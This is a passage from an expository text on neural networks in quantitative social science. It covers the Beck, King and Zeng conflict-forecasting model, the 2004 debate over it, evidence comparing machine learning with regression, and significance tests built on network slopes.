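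Beck, King and Zeng conjectured that most causes of conflict have tiny effects for nearly all pairs of countries and large, stable effects where war is already likely. Swaziland and St. Lucia have practically no chance of fighting each other, so a slightly less democratic government in either would have no detectable effect. If Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, the probability of war between them might drop sharply. A model that estimates a single effect of democracy for all pairs averages thousands of effects near zero with a few large ones. The resulting estimate looks like noise and changes whenever a few dangerous pairs enter or leave the data.

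The usual model in the field was logistic regression, or logit, which is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes:

probability of conflict = S(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where S(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

S is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope of the probability with respect to the first variable is b₁ × p × (1 − p), where p is the pair's probability of conflict. If b₁ is 0.5, the slope is about 0.01 for a pair at 2 percent risk and 0.09 for a pair at 25 percent. So a logit already gives larger effects to pairs at higher risk, and the conjecture adds something only if effects grow faster than this or depend on how the variables combine. Beck and colleagues expected both. They also pointed out that a logit of conflict gives nearly every pair a probability just above zero, where the slopes hardly differ.

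A researcher can let effects vary in a logit by adding products of variables, such as democracy times a shared border, but she has to know which products to add. Adding many of them makes the estimates unstable because the products are highly correlated with each other.

### A logit of logits

Their network has a single hidden layer, and they introduced it to political scientists as a logit with more logits inside:

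probability of conflict = S(g₀ + g₁ × S(sum 1) + g₂ × S(sum 2) + … + g₂₅ × S(sum 25))

Each numbered sum is a constant plus a weighted sum of all the explanatory variables, with its own set of weights. The slope in one variable is now

p × (1 − p) × sum over hidden units of [g × h × (1 − h) × the variable's weight in that unit]

where h is the unit's output. Every h depends on all the variables, so the slope does too, and it can be positive for one pair of countries and negative for another. In a plain logit the sign of b₁ fixes the direction for all pairs.

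With seven explanatory variables and 25 hidden units, the network has 226 parameters, against 8 in the logit. To keep it from fitting noise, Beck and colleagues used Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before the data are considered. They gave every weight a normal prior centered on zero. Small weights keep the inner S-curves nearly straight, so the fitted function stays smooth unless the data strongly support a bend. Each variable had its own setting for how tightly the prior held its weights near zero, and the procedure estimated these settings from the data. The settings are a rough guide to relevance, since a very tight one would mean that the variable hardly matters, but the article does not report them.

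To choose the number of hidden units, Beck, King and Zeng tried nine sizes from 5 to 50 on parts of the earlier data held out of training. Networks with 25 units did clearly better than those with 20, and larger ones were not significantly better than those with 25. They knew that several sets of weights give the same probabilities, but this did not matter because they never interpreted the weights.

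### Fourteen disputes out of 84

The data cover 23,529 dyad-years, each a pair of countries in one year, between 1947 and 1989. Beck and colleagues kept only pairs that were neighbors or included a major power, since other pairs rarely fight. The outcome is the start of a militarized dispute, which can be a threat or show of force as well as a war. Disputes began in 976 dyad-years, or 4.1 percent.

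The explanatory variables were standard: whether the countries share a border, whether they are allies, how similar their alliances are, how unequal their military strength is, a democracy score from −10 to +10 for each country, and the number of years since their last dispute. Beck and colleagues fitted a logit and the network to data from 1947–85 and held out 1986–89 as test data, which they used once.

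They counted a dispute as forecast if its predicted probability was at least 0.5. The network forecast 16.7 percent of the disputes in the test years and the logit none. The article gives percentages for disputes and for peaceful dyad-years, which convert into these counts:

| Test years, 1986–89 | Logit | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes forecast, out of 84 | 0 | 14 |
| False alarms, out of 2,398 peaceful dyad-years | 0 | 14 |
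| Correct forecasts of either kind, out of 2,482 | 2,398 | 2,398 |

The two models both get 96.6 percent of all forecasts right. The network is better only if catching a dispute matters more than avoiding a false alarm. It probably does for a foreign ministry, as Beck and colleagues argue, but the comparison of 17 percent with zero covers only the disputes each model caught and leaves out the false alarms.

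In the training years, the network correctly predicted 25.3 percent of the disputes, with about 226 hits and 85 false alarms. About 73 percent of its dispute predictions were right in those years, compared with 50 percent in the test years. Beck and colleagues attribute the lower share of disputes predicted in the test years to slight overfitting or to changes in world politics after 1985, and they note that the network's highest probabilities were too high in the test years. Because there were only 84 disputes in the test years, the 16.7 percent share predicted is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 25 percent.

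The logit's score of zero is partly due to the threshold. If 1,000 pairs each have a 0.10 probability of a dispute, about 100 disputes will occur, but a model that gives every pair its correct probability would forecast none of them at a threshold of 0.5. Beck and colleagues therefore also sorted the predictions into bins one tenth wide and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of pairs that had a dispute. In the training years, both models were accurate at low probabilities, but the logit was inaccurate above about 0.25. In the test years, both were again accurate at low probabilities, and only the network made high predictions, some above 0.90. They wrote that no other threshold would have brought the logit close to the network.

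They also tried a generalized additive model, which excludes most combinations of variables. It identified 5.6 percent of the disputes in the training years. This suggests that the network's advantage comes mostly from combinations, as the conjecture requires, but the comparison uses training data, which favors more flexible models.

### Graphs where the coefficients would be

The network's weights were "almost impossible to interpret directly", so Beck and colleagues drew what they called marginal effect graphs. For military asymmetry, they fixed all the other variables at chosen values, moved asymmetry from 0 (equal strength) to 1 (all the strength on one side), and plotted the predicted probability of a dispute. Vertical bars extend one standard error above and below the predicted probability.

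The curve depends on where the other variables are fixed, so Beck, King and Zeng drew each graph twice. For high-risk pairs they fixed the other variables at their medians among the dyad-years with a dispute, and for low-risk pairs at their medians among the peaceful dyad-years. They drew the same two graphs for the logit.

In the graphs for low-risk pairs, most variables have little effect. In the high-risk graphs, the logit gives a pair that fought last year a probability below 0.25 of fighting again. The network gives almost 0.80, and this falls to nearly zero over about a decade. The effect of a shared border is more than twice as large in the network as in the logit. When one side gains military strength, the risk in the network first rises and then falls, as some game-theoretic work on war predicts. In high-risk pairs, a large change in military asymmetry can move the network's probability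 by more than 50 percentage points, but the variable has almost no effect in the logit, which is the same problem as with hours in the invented data.

For democracy, Beck, King and Zeng used a contour plot with one country's score on each axis. When the risk of conflict is low, how democratic either country is hardly matters. When the risk is high, democracy can change the probability of conflict by about 40 percentage points, mostly where both countries score high. Pairs in which both countries have middling scores are the most prone to conflict, and pairs that include an extreme autocracy fall in between. These results support a narrower form than usual of the democratic peace, the theory that democracies rarely fight each other. But few pairs have two middling scores, and Beck and colleagues add that the confidence intervals are much wider there.

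The invented data show why the larger curves at high risk need careful reading. Suppose a survey records only whether each person is satisfied with life, and the probability of a yes is S(2 × income − hours²). A network that has learned this function gives the following probabilities:

| | Average hours | One unit above or below | Two units above or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income two units below average | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
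| Income one unit above average | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Hours can change the probability by 76 percentage points for the richer person and by less than 2 for the poorer one, even though hours enter the formula in the same way for both and the formula contains no product of hours and income. The S-curve alone produces the difference. A larger effect in the high-risk graph is therefore not enough to confirm that variables combine in complicated ways. Beck and colleagues compare the graphs with those from a logit, but their logit had no squared terms, and one with a squared term for hours would reproduce the whole table.

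A graph also lacks most of what a row of a regression table contains. Hours and military asymmetry have no single direction, and the graphs correctly show none. The graphs do show effect sizes (40 points, 50 points), but each applies to one setting of the other variables, so a reader can't use them to rank the variables by importance. The standard-error bars describe the uncertainty of each predicted probability. A p-value for a variable would require the uncertainty of the whole curve's departure from a flat line, which can't be calculated from the bars because errors at neighboring points tend to go in the same direction. The bars also depend on a normal approximation around one training solution. Averaging the slopes over all pairs would give one number per variable, but under the conjecture that average is close to zero for most of them.

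The estimated effect of one variable can depend heavily on the values at which the others are fixed. *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management* (2007) trained a network on similar disputes and set one variable to its highest value while holding the others at their lowest. Democracy and the ratio of military capability could each turn the forecast to peace. With all the other variables at their highest values, no single variable could turn the forecast to conflict. Probably no real pair of countries has all its variables at an extreme, so these forecasts come from a region where the network had little data. Fixing the other variables at their medians is safer, although medians taken separately for each variable can also describe a pair that does not exist.

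### The exchange of 2004

de Marchi, Gelpi and Grynaviski (2004), in *Untangling Neural Nets*, found strengths in the article but disputed the logit that Beck and colleagues had chosen as the comparison, their standards for assessing forecasts, and what such a flexible model means for theory. They repeated the analysis with a more complete logit and added linear discriminant analysis, an older technique that looks for the weighted sum of variables that best separates two groups. The network did not do substantially better than either. Since accuracy gave no reason to prefer it, they recommended the traditional models, which are better suited to testing hypotheses.

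The first objection is serious. A network that beats a poor logit may have found only a squared term that a careful researcher would have included, like the one for hours in the invented data.

In the same issue, Beck, King and Zeng (2004), in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict*, replied that the network still forecast substantially better than the critics' logit on the same data. They reported that the network improves on the logit by as much as the logit improves on a model with no theoretical variables. This comparison is hard to convert into a number of disputes correctly forecast. The gain could also be modest, because in their 2000 article the logit's theoretical variables, apart from a shared border and the years of peace, had very small effects.

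Beck, King and Zeng argued that the critics' result disappears when one judges both models by the same criterion, and they called the logit "merely a limiting special case" of the network. Near zero the S-curve is almost a straight line, with S(z) roughly equal to 0.5 + z ÷ 4. If a hidden unit's input weights are tiny, its output is therefore almost a straight-line function of the variables, and a large final weight can restore the original scale. The network then gives almost the same probabilities as a logit, so it can always fit the training data about as well. But it may forecast new cases worse, because its extra freedom may let it fit noise, so this part of the reply does not settle which model forecasts better.

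Beck and colleagues' argument about democracy is stronger. They wrote that the critics' logit "assumed, rather than estimated" the effect of democracy on war. A researcher who specifies a logit chooses in advance which shapes the effect can take. If she enters democracy as a linear term, the model cannot find a peak of conflict among regimes in the middle of the democracy scale, and the p-value is for the best-fitting straight line, as it is for hours in the invented data.

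Both sides accepted that researchers should judge conflict models by their forecasts of cases outside the training data, which was not common practice in the field. According to the reply, the critics' results also agreed with the original conjecture. The two sides still disagreed about whether the network had a large advantage. The two articles used different logits and different measures, and the test years contained only 84 disputes, too few to tell modest differences from chance. The critics were right that the 2000 network offered no way to test a hypothesis about one variable. In 2004, a researcher could get a p-value by assuming the shape of a variable's effect, or use a network to describe the shape without a p-value.

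Later accounts of the study do not reflect this mixed result. The atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, lists the critics' article as the only replication of *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* and records the outcome as "failed". That is too harsh, since the critics changed the comparison model and the reply found an advantage on the same data. By contrast, *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) repeats the figures of 17 percent against 0 but omits the false alarms. It adds that the original article provoked much debate and some interest in networks but no substantial literature on predicting conflict.

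### Whether flexible models predict social outcomes better

The question of whether machine learning beats logistic regression came up again in later research on civil war. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, a draft from 2021, examined 15 recent papers that predicted civil war and tested their models on held-out cases. Twelve shared complete code and data. After the draft corrected the errors it found and reran the analyses, claims that machine learning beat logistic regression did not hold up.

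There is also little evidence of large gains outside conflict research. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, a 2006 paper on prediction in general, found that simple models often had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the best model. Doohan and colleagues' review of many fields found that neither neural networks nor additive models consistently performed better.

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose main results appeared in 2020, was a large test of prediction in social science. Hundreds of researchers received survey data on American children from birth to age nine and competed, using any method they chose, to predict six outcomes at age 15 for the children and their families. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict* that none of the submissions was very accurate, and that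 the best ones only modestly outperformed a linear regression with four variables that an expert had chosen.

Six outcomes might not be representative, so Cantrell and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, including school suspension, household income and the interviewer's impression that a teenager seemed nervous. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models of 17 kinds, among them neural networks, on as many as 2,121 families. They used one part of the data to pick the best model and another to measure its accuracy. The selected models had a median R² of 0.03. The researchers compared each selected model with a regression on the single variable that had the strongest linear association with the outcome. The median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was 0.06. For 31 percent of the outcomes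 the one-variable regression did better, because in small samples the model that looks best during selection is often not the best on new families.

The largest gains were not due to complexity either. For a teenager's measured height, the best model had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a regression on sex alone. The regression also reached 0.62 when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine.

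This is strong evidence about ordinary practice with surveys, but weaker evidence about what a network could find. Before fitting anything, the procedure kept between 1 and 50 variables, chosen by their linear or rank correlation with the outcome. In the invented data, hours has zero linear and rank correlation with well-being, so this screening would probably discard it, and a network could not then find the arch. The winning model could use more variables as well as a more flexible form, so the comparison does not separate these two advantages. Some of the candidates were penalized linear regressions. The Challenge is a useful check on the screening problem, because its participants chose their own methods and the results were similar for the shared outcomes.

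*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns against concluding from the Challenge that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because larger samples and more informative variables might improve the predictions. The paper accepts the narrower conclusions that accuracy will probably be low with the data researchers typically have, and that simple models with a few variables often predict about as well as complex ones.

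Better variables may matter more than the sample or the model. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than population registers, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. They expect flexible models to gain more on registers, which have many more cases and contain variables that were not designed for social research. They also suggest that TabPFN, a network pretrained on many tables, might do better on surveys, but they have not tried it on theirs.

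A researcher with a few thousand cases can easily check whether her own data are an exception by comparing the network's predictions on held-out cases with those of a regression that includes the squared terms and products she would seriously consider. If the network predicts clearly better, the regression's p-values come from a model that misses something important. If the two predict equally well, the network may still attribute the outcome to different variables than the regression does, as it can with income and schooling in version two of the invented data.

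## Derivatives of the network: average effects and a significance test

Beck, King and Zeng drew a curve for each variable. To summarize a variable in a regression table, a researcher can instead report its average slope. She calculates how steeply the network's prediction rises or falls with that input at each person's values in her data, then averages the results. Economists have long done this with logits, whose slopes also vary from case to case, and they call the result the average marginal effect.

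### The average slope

average marginal effect = (1 ÷ n) × sum over people of (slope of the prediction in the input, at that person's values)

The slope is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input. The software that trains a network already computes derivatives, so calculating the slope takes little extra computation. The slope also avoids the ambiguity of connection weights, because networks that make the same predictions have the same slopes.

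If a network has learned the true function of the invented data, the average slope is 2 for income and 0 for schooling. Both are right, and the income slope gives a direction and an effect size in units of well-being. The average slope for hours is also 0, because the rises and falls in well-being cancel.

Some researchers report the slope for a person with average values on every input. That does not help here because the curve is level at average hours, the top of the arch. Researchers can also choose the input values themselves, but the slope then applies only to people with similar values.

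### Moving an input by a whole step

A slope describes a very small change, but readers usually take it as the effect of one more unit. For a person with hours of 0.5 the slope is −1, while a full extra unit lowers well-being by 2. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend giving up derivatives for this reason and using what they call the forward marginal effect:

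forward marginal effect = prediction after adding a step to the input − prediction at the person's actual values

This is the exact change in the prediction, whatever the shape of the curve. It also works for models built from decision trees, whose predictions are flat between jumps and so have a slope of zero almost everywhere. For a yes-or-no input such as smoking, the step is a switch from one category to the other.

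In the invented data, the forward effect of adding one unit of hours is −2 × hours − 1, which averages −1. The effect of subtracting one unit is 2 × hours − 1, which also averages −1. Well-being therefore falls by one unit on average whether hours increase or decrease, and a researcher who computes both steps can see that hours matter. For income, adding one unit has an effect of +2 and subtracting one has an effect of −2.

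A single forward effect can still mislead. A person who goes from −0.5 to +0.5 crosses the top of the arch and ends where she started, with an effect of exactly 0. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure, which works like an R² for the path between the two points:

non-linearity measure = 1 − (squared distance of the curve from the straight line joining its ends) ÷ (squared distance of the curve from its own average)

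Both distances are added up along the step. A value of 1 means the curve is a straight line. For the person who goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the measure is 0.90, so "two units lower" fairly describes what happens on the way. For the person who crosses the top, it is −5, so the zero should not be read as no influence.

The researcher has to choose the step, and a long one can move people outside the region covered by the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on an input between −5 and 5. The forward effects of a one-unit step became erratic for every case above 4, because those steps ended outside the range of the training data. When inputs are correlated, a shorter step can cause the same problem. In version two of the invented data, people with the same schooling differ in income with a standard deviation of only 0.44. Adding a whole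 unit of income while holding schooling fixed therefore moves a person by more than two standard deviations, to a combination of schooling and income that is rare in the training data.

Scholbeck and colleagues also argue against summarizing a curved relation in one average. They would use a regression tree to split people into groups with similar effects and report an average for each group. For hours, the best single split is at the average, and one extra unit has an average effect of +0.6 for people below it and −2.6 for people above. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) provide this procedure in the R package *fmeffects*, and they caution that the groups a tree finds can change considerably from sample to sample. Two rows for hours are worth reporting to get the direction right, but a reader of the table would want to know that another sample might have produced different rows.

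### Why there is no standard error

The R package marginaleffects computes average slopes and average step effects for more than 100 kinds of model. Its tutorial *Machine Learning* predicts the sex of 333 penguins from their bills, islands and species with three models. In a logit, one more millimeter of bill lowers the probability that a penguin is female by 10.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. The decrease is 7.6 points in a random forest and 9.8 in boosted trees, another method that combines many trees, but neither estimate has a standard error. The gap between two of the species is 56 points in the logit, 16 in the forest and 44 in the boosted trees, and the reader cannot tell how much of that disagreement is noise.

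The marginaleffects package normally computes standard errors with the delta method. This method calculates how much the average effect would change if each coefficient changed a little, then multiplies these changes with the variance-covariance matrix to get the variance of the average effect. The matrix records how much each coefficient would vary from sample to sample and how far the coefficients would vary together. A logit has such a matrix, but *Machine learning*, a chapter of the book on the package, explains that machine learning models typically do not, so the software prints only the estimate.

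A neural network with more hidden units than it needs has no usable covariance matrix for its weights, because some of the variances are infinite. McInerney and Burke's small networks do have one, so the delta method would work for them. For a larger network, the researcher can use the bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling her data and retraining the network to see how much the average effect varies.

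The average slope of hours is zero in the population, so a correct test of the average slope should find nothing, even with a perfect standard error. To detect an effect of hours, we need to test a different hypothesis, that the slope is zero for *everybody*.

### Squaring the slopes

Horel and Giesecke test that hypothesis by squaring each slope before averaging:

mean squared slope = (1 ÷ n) × sum over people of (slope of the prediction in the input)²

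If an input has no influence, the true function is flat in it everywhere and the population value of the statistic is zero. Any influence makes the value positive, because squared slopes cannot cancel out. For income the value is 2² = 4. For hours the slope is −2 × hours, so the value is the average of 4 × hours², which is also 4.

| | Income | Hours | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 2 | 0 | 0 |
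| Average change for one step up | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average change for one step down | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean squared slope | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Variance contributed, version one | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean squared slope, network that splits income's slope with schooling | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The cost is the sign. An income slope of −2 would give 4 too, so the statistic does not show which way an input works. A researcher can recover the direction by reporting the average slope next to it, because

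mean squared slope = (average slope)² + variance of the slopes

This is 4 + 0 for income and 0 + 4 for hours, so all of income's influence goes in one direction, while the influence of hours has no overall direction.

The square root of this effect size, the mean squared slope, is a typical slope in units of the outcome. It is 2 for both inputs, although income contributes twice as much variance to well-being as hours. When the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the mean squared slope is at least as large as the variance an input contributes, and the two are equal only when the relation is a straight line. Curved relations therefore look stronger on this measure than on Cohen's f².

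The statistic describes the fitted network. The last row of the table shows that in version two, if the network divides income's slope between income and schooling, schooling has a mean squared slope of 1.

### The distribution under no influence

A trained network's predictions always vary at least slightly with schooling, so the statistic is above zero even if schooling is irrelevant. To compute a p-value, the researcher has to know how far above zero the statistic would be by chance alone. The usual normal distribution centered on zero doesn't apply, because the statistic is based on squares and can't be negative.

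Horel and Giesecke derive the distribution for large samples. They let the hidden layer grow with the number of cases, so that the network can eventually approximate any sufficiently smooth function. The gap between the fitted function and the true one varies from sample to sample and shrinks as cases are added. With their eight simulated inputs, halving this gap takes well over ten times as many cases, whereas halving the error of a regression coefficient takes four times as many.

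Their first theorem describes the gap after it is scaled up to offset this shrinking. If every smooth function, up to some limit on roughness, receives a normally distributed random score, and similar functions receive similar scores, then the scaled gap behaves in large samples like the function with the highest score. Their second theorem starts from the true slope of an irrelevant input, which is zero, so any slope the fitted network has for that input must come from the gap. The scaled test statistic therefore behaves like the mean squared slope of the highest-scoring function with respect to that input. Writing that function as a sum of waves turns this mean into a weighted mixture of chi-square variables, which are squares of standard normal variables.

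The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units and weights of limited size. It requires that a manageable number of functions can approximate all possible networks to any given precision. A known theorem guarantees this for one hidden layer, but the best bounds available to Horel and Giesecke for deeper networks were too loose. This leaves a gap in the proof but does not show that the test fails in deep networks.

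The theory also requires inputs with a continuous distribution. This condition matters more for social science because it excludes sex, smoking and most other survey items with a few categories.

Horel and Giesecke offer two methods for computing the threshold. The series method draws random values from the mixture, which is cut off after a limited number of waves. This method requires the limit on roughness, which is unknown. The test rejects too often if the assumed limit is too low and misses real effects if it is too high. They estimate the limit by adding inputs of pure noise to the network and seeing how large the test statistics for those inputs become.

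The discretization method replaces the set of all smooth functions with 500 untrained networks that have random weights. The computer draws a random score for each network, picks the one with the highest score, and records its mean squared slope in the input. After 10,000 rounds, the threshold is the value that only 5 percent of the recorded slopes exceed. This method is easy to program, but the threshold depends on how steep the random networks are, and therefore on the rule for drawing their weights.

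### Eight inputs and 100,000 cases

To try the test, Horel and Giesecke generated 100,000 training cases from

Y = 8 + X1² + X2 × X3 + cos(X4) + e^(X5 × X6) + 0.1 × X7 + noise

The inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. An eighth input, X8, has no effect on the output. A fitted network with 25 hidden units had a squared error of 0.00031 on test data, against 0.35 for a linear regression, which did hardly better than guessing the average.

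Because the formula is known, a reader can work out by hand what the statistic should be. The slope in X1 is 2 × X1, and its square is 4 × X1². The average of X1² between −1 and 1 is 1/3, so the mean square should be 4/3, and the network's value was 1.31. The slope in X2 is X3, so its mean square should be 1/3, and the network's value was 0.332.

Horel and Giesecke compare this with the loss from retraining the network without the input. Without X1, the best guess for X1² is its average, which gives a squared error of 1/5 − 1/9 = 0.089. Without X2, the best guess for X2 × X3 is zero, which gives a squared error of 1/9.

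| Input | Mean squared slope, by hand | Mean squared slope, network | Loss without the input, by hand | Loss without the input, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (squared) | 1.333 | 1.31 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| X2 and X3 (product) | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| X4 (cosine) | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| X5 and X6 (exponential of product) | 0.487 | 0.48 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| X7 (straight line) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
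| X8 (no influence) | 0 | 0.000004 | 0 | 0.000003 |

The network reproduces both sets of numbers well, but the inputs rank differently on each. X1 has by far the largest mean squared slope, yet leaving out any one of X2, X3, X5 and X6 reduces accuracy more than leaving out X1. X1² is steep near −1 and 1 but doesn't vary much overall, so relative to the variance it contributes, its mean squared slope is five times that of the straight line in X7. "Most influential" can therefore mean having the largest mean squared slope or reducing accuracy most when left out, and a researcher has to decide which one her question is about.

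For the significance test, they repeated the whole exercise on 250 fresh data sets, at the 5 percent level:

| Share of data sets in which the input tested as significant | X1 to X6 | X7 | X8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test in a linear regression | 5 to 10% | 100% | 4% |
| Network test, series method | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Network test, discretization method | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The t-test detected only the one input that enters linearly. For each of the other six, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of zero, like hours in the invented data, and the test flagged them about as often as expected by chance. This case was designed to be hard for regression, though a regression with squares and products would have detected all six.

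With the series method, the network test declared the irrelevant input X8 significant in 35 percent of the data sets, seven times the nominal rate. Horel and Giesecke suspect that the approximate distribution understates how much the statistic varies. With the discretization method, the test never flagged X8, which they describe as "perfect power and size". That description is generous, because a test at the 5 percent level should flag an irrelevant input in about 12 of 250 data sets, so the threshold is too high. The high threshold did no harm here because the noise was tiny (the best possible R² for these data is above 0.999), but it could hide real effects when signals are weak, as in a typical survey.

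They also tried correlated inputs, and the discretization method flagged X8 in 0.4 percent of the data sets. But the correlations were between inputs that matter, such as X5 and X6. X8 was independent of everything else, so the experiment does not cover the harder case of an irrelevant input that is strongly correlated with a relevant one, like schooling in version two.

Horel and Giesecke then applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 inputs. All but four inputs were significant at the 5 percent level, which is unsurprising with so many cases. The largest statistics were for the previous sale price (1.64), the land area (1.62) and the month of sale (1.34), while house size came tenth (0.06). The statistic for the month is suspiciously large. Its square root is about 1.16 and the outcome is the logarithm of the price, so a typical slope would more than triple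 the price for a shift of one standard deviation, which is three or four months. No seasonal effect is that large. More likely, the fitted curve is steep between whole months, where there are no sales to constrain it.

### Resampling in place of a formula

Tests on slopes before 2020 used resampling to set their thresholds. According to Horel and Giesecke, Racine proposed one in 1997 for kernel regression, a method that predicts each case from the cases around it, and used the bootstrap to find the distribution of the test statistic. In 2001 White and Racine derived distributions for two statistics of variable significance in neural networks and again estimated them by bootstrap. Horel and Giesecke wanted a formula instead because retraining a network hundreds of times on a large data set takes a lot of computation.

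Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, went back to resampling for networks of moderate size. They doubt that researchers can trust a large-sample formula in practice, because nobody can check that training has found the best weights, and the formula would also have to account for the randomness of training.

Their test uses the same mean squared slope. The researcher trains the network and computes the statistic for an input such as schooling. She then shuffles only the schooling column across people, trains a new network and computes the statistic again. She repeats this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled statistics that exceed the original one. The test requires no limit on roughness and no random networks, and it works with any number of hidden layers.

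With 500 cases and independent inputs, the false positive rate was between 2.4 and 5.6 percent for networks with one and two hidden layers. The network test was about as good as an additive model when the true relations were smooth, and clearly better when the outcome depended on products of inputs that switched on and off.

The test produces too many false positives when inputs are correlated. Mandel and Barnett simulated eight inputs and tested one that had no influence. The false positive rate was 5 percent with independent inputs, 9 percent with an average correlation of 0.13, and 32 percent with 0.60. Shuffling a column removes its link to the other inputs as well as to the outcome, so the test compares the input with a column that is much easier to tell apart from the rest.

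In a linear regression on version two of the invented data, with 1,000 cases, the coefficient of schooling has a standard deviation of 0.18 across samples. Shuffling the schooling column removes its correlation with income and lowers the standard deviation to 0.08. If researchers judge significance against the shuffled coefficients, they will find schooling significant in about 39 percent of samples. This is a serious restriction for survey researchers, whose inputs are rarely close to independent.

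Mandel and Barnett's medical example is similar. They took their high correlations from a questionnaire on concussion symptoms, and one of their applications tests two of its items, headache and dizziness, side by side. Both were significant predictors of the total symptom score, a result that is certainly right because the total is a sum that includes them.

They add a second test that may be more useful to social scientists than the first. It tests whether an input's slope is the same for everybody, whatever the input's value. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the differences between the individual slopes and their average, and measures how far the curve is from flat. For comparison, she fits an additive model with a straight-line term for the input, creates new outcomes by shuffling that model's errors, and trains a network on each set. With 500 cases, the test flagged a straight line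 5 percent of the time, a squared and a cubic term every time, an absolute value 94 percent of the time and a sine wave 86 percent.

In the invented data, this test would distinguish income from hours. If it detects no curvature, the researcher can report the average slope, with its sign, as a fair summary. If it detects curvature, she needs to report a curve or separate rows instead. The test requires 500 trainings per input, which is easy for a small survey but infeasible for a large network.

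### Deeper networks

Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2023), in *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, extend Horel and Giesecke's theory to networks with several hidden layers, the kind researchers in finance mostly use. The theory requires a smooth activation function, such as tanh, and bounded weights. The test statistic is again the mean squared slope, and they compute the threshold with random networks.

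They tested it on simulated stock returns, which were noisier and more realistic than the eight-input formula. The data had 18,000 to 36,000 observations and 50 or 100 characteristics per company, three of which determined the expected return. At the 5 percent level, the test found the true inputs in 69 to 82 percent of the runs. It also flagged other inputs in 12 to 20 percent. This false positive rate is two to four times the nominal one, though they call it low. Part of the difficulty is that the theory multiplies the statistic by a factor containing an unknown constant, so the p-value depends on a number the researcher has to supply. When they built the threshold from random networks with two or three hidden layers instead of one, the test found the true inputs less often.

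In the test on American stocks from 1967 to 2019, only a few of 78 company characteristics were significant at the 1 percent level in all five networks. The strongest was the previous month's return, followed by measures of how heavily a share is traded. None of the eight macroeconomic predictors was significant. This is weak evidence that they do not matter, because every company has the same value of a macroeconomic predictor in a given month and the 20-year training period contains only 240 months. The theory also assumes that observations are independent, but the returns of different companies in the same month are not independent.

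Both theories leave out the ReLU activation function, the most common choice in deep networks. Fan, Wang and Zhao (2024) explain the problem in *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression*. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. Its predictions can be close to the truth while its slopes are far from it.

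The four-unit network for the invented data, for example, accounts for 88 percent of the variance of the arch in hours but only about 55 percent of the variance in the arch's slopes. Its slope is +2.2 for everyone below average hours and −2.2 for everyone above, whereas the true slope changes steadily with hours. The network's mean squared slope for hours is 4.84 instead of 4.

Fan and colleagues fix this by averaging the slope over a small neighborhood around each point. They show that when the network grows with the sample, the slopes converge at the desired rate only with this smoothing. A simpler fix is to train with a rounded version of the curve, as *Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression* (2024) does.

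Fan and colleagues also deal with correlated inputs by assuming that a few hidden factors drive many observed inputs, as social position might drive income, schooling, housing and occupation. They estimate the factors from the inputs and then test whether one input has a slope when the factors are held fixed. After further corrections, their statistic follows a normal distribution when the input adds nothing, so the p-value is easy to compute.

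The method needs many inputs per factor. With only income and schooling, the best estimate of social position would be roughly their average. Anyone who knows the average and the schooling can work out the income exactly, so schooling would test as significant. With 30 indicators this problem nearly disappears, but the hypothesis changes from "schooling matters when income is held fixed" to "schooling matters when social position is held fixed". In many studies these are different questions.

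### A test for each person

*Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the p-value with a Bayesian measure. The method trains a network that has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Drawing many sets of weights gives a distribution of slopes for each person. The evidence for "no influence" is 1 minus the total probability of all slopes more plausible than zero. A value near 1 supports no influence, and a value near 0 is evidence against it.

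This gives a separate result for every person. To get one number per input, they sort the individual values and pick one, which in their experiments is the median. An input then counts as irrelevant if more than half of the people show no clear slope.

They reused the formula with eight inputs but raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 1, which limited any model's R² to about 0.26. The irrelevant input had a p-value of 0.64, and the six inputs with curved effects had p-values of 0.03 or less. The one input with a straight-line effect had a p-value of 0.28, which is not significant at the 5 percent level, although the ordinary t-test detected it easily. In another simulation with 100 inputs, half of them irrelevant, their method classified every input correctly with 10,000 cases. With 1,000 cases, about 18 percent of the inputs it flagged as significant were irrelevant.

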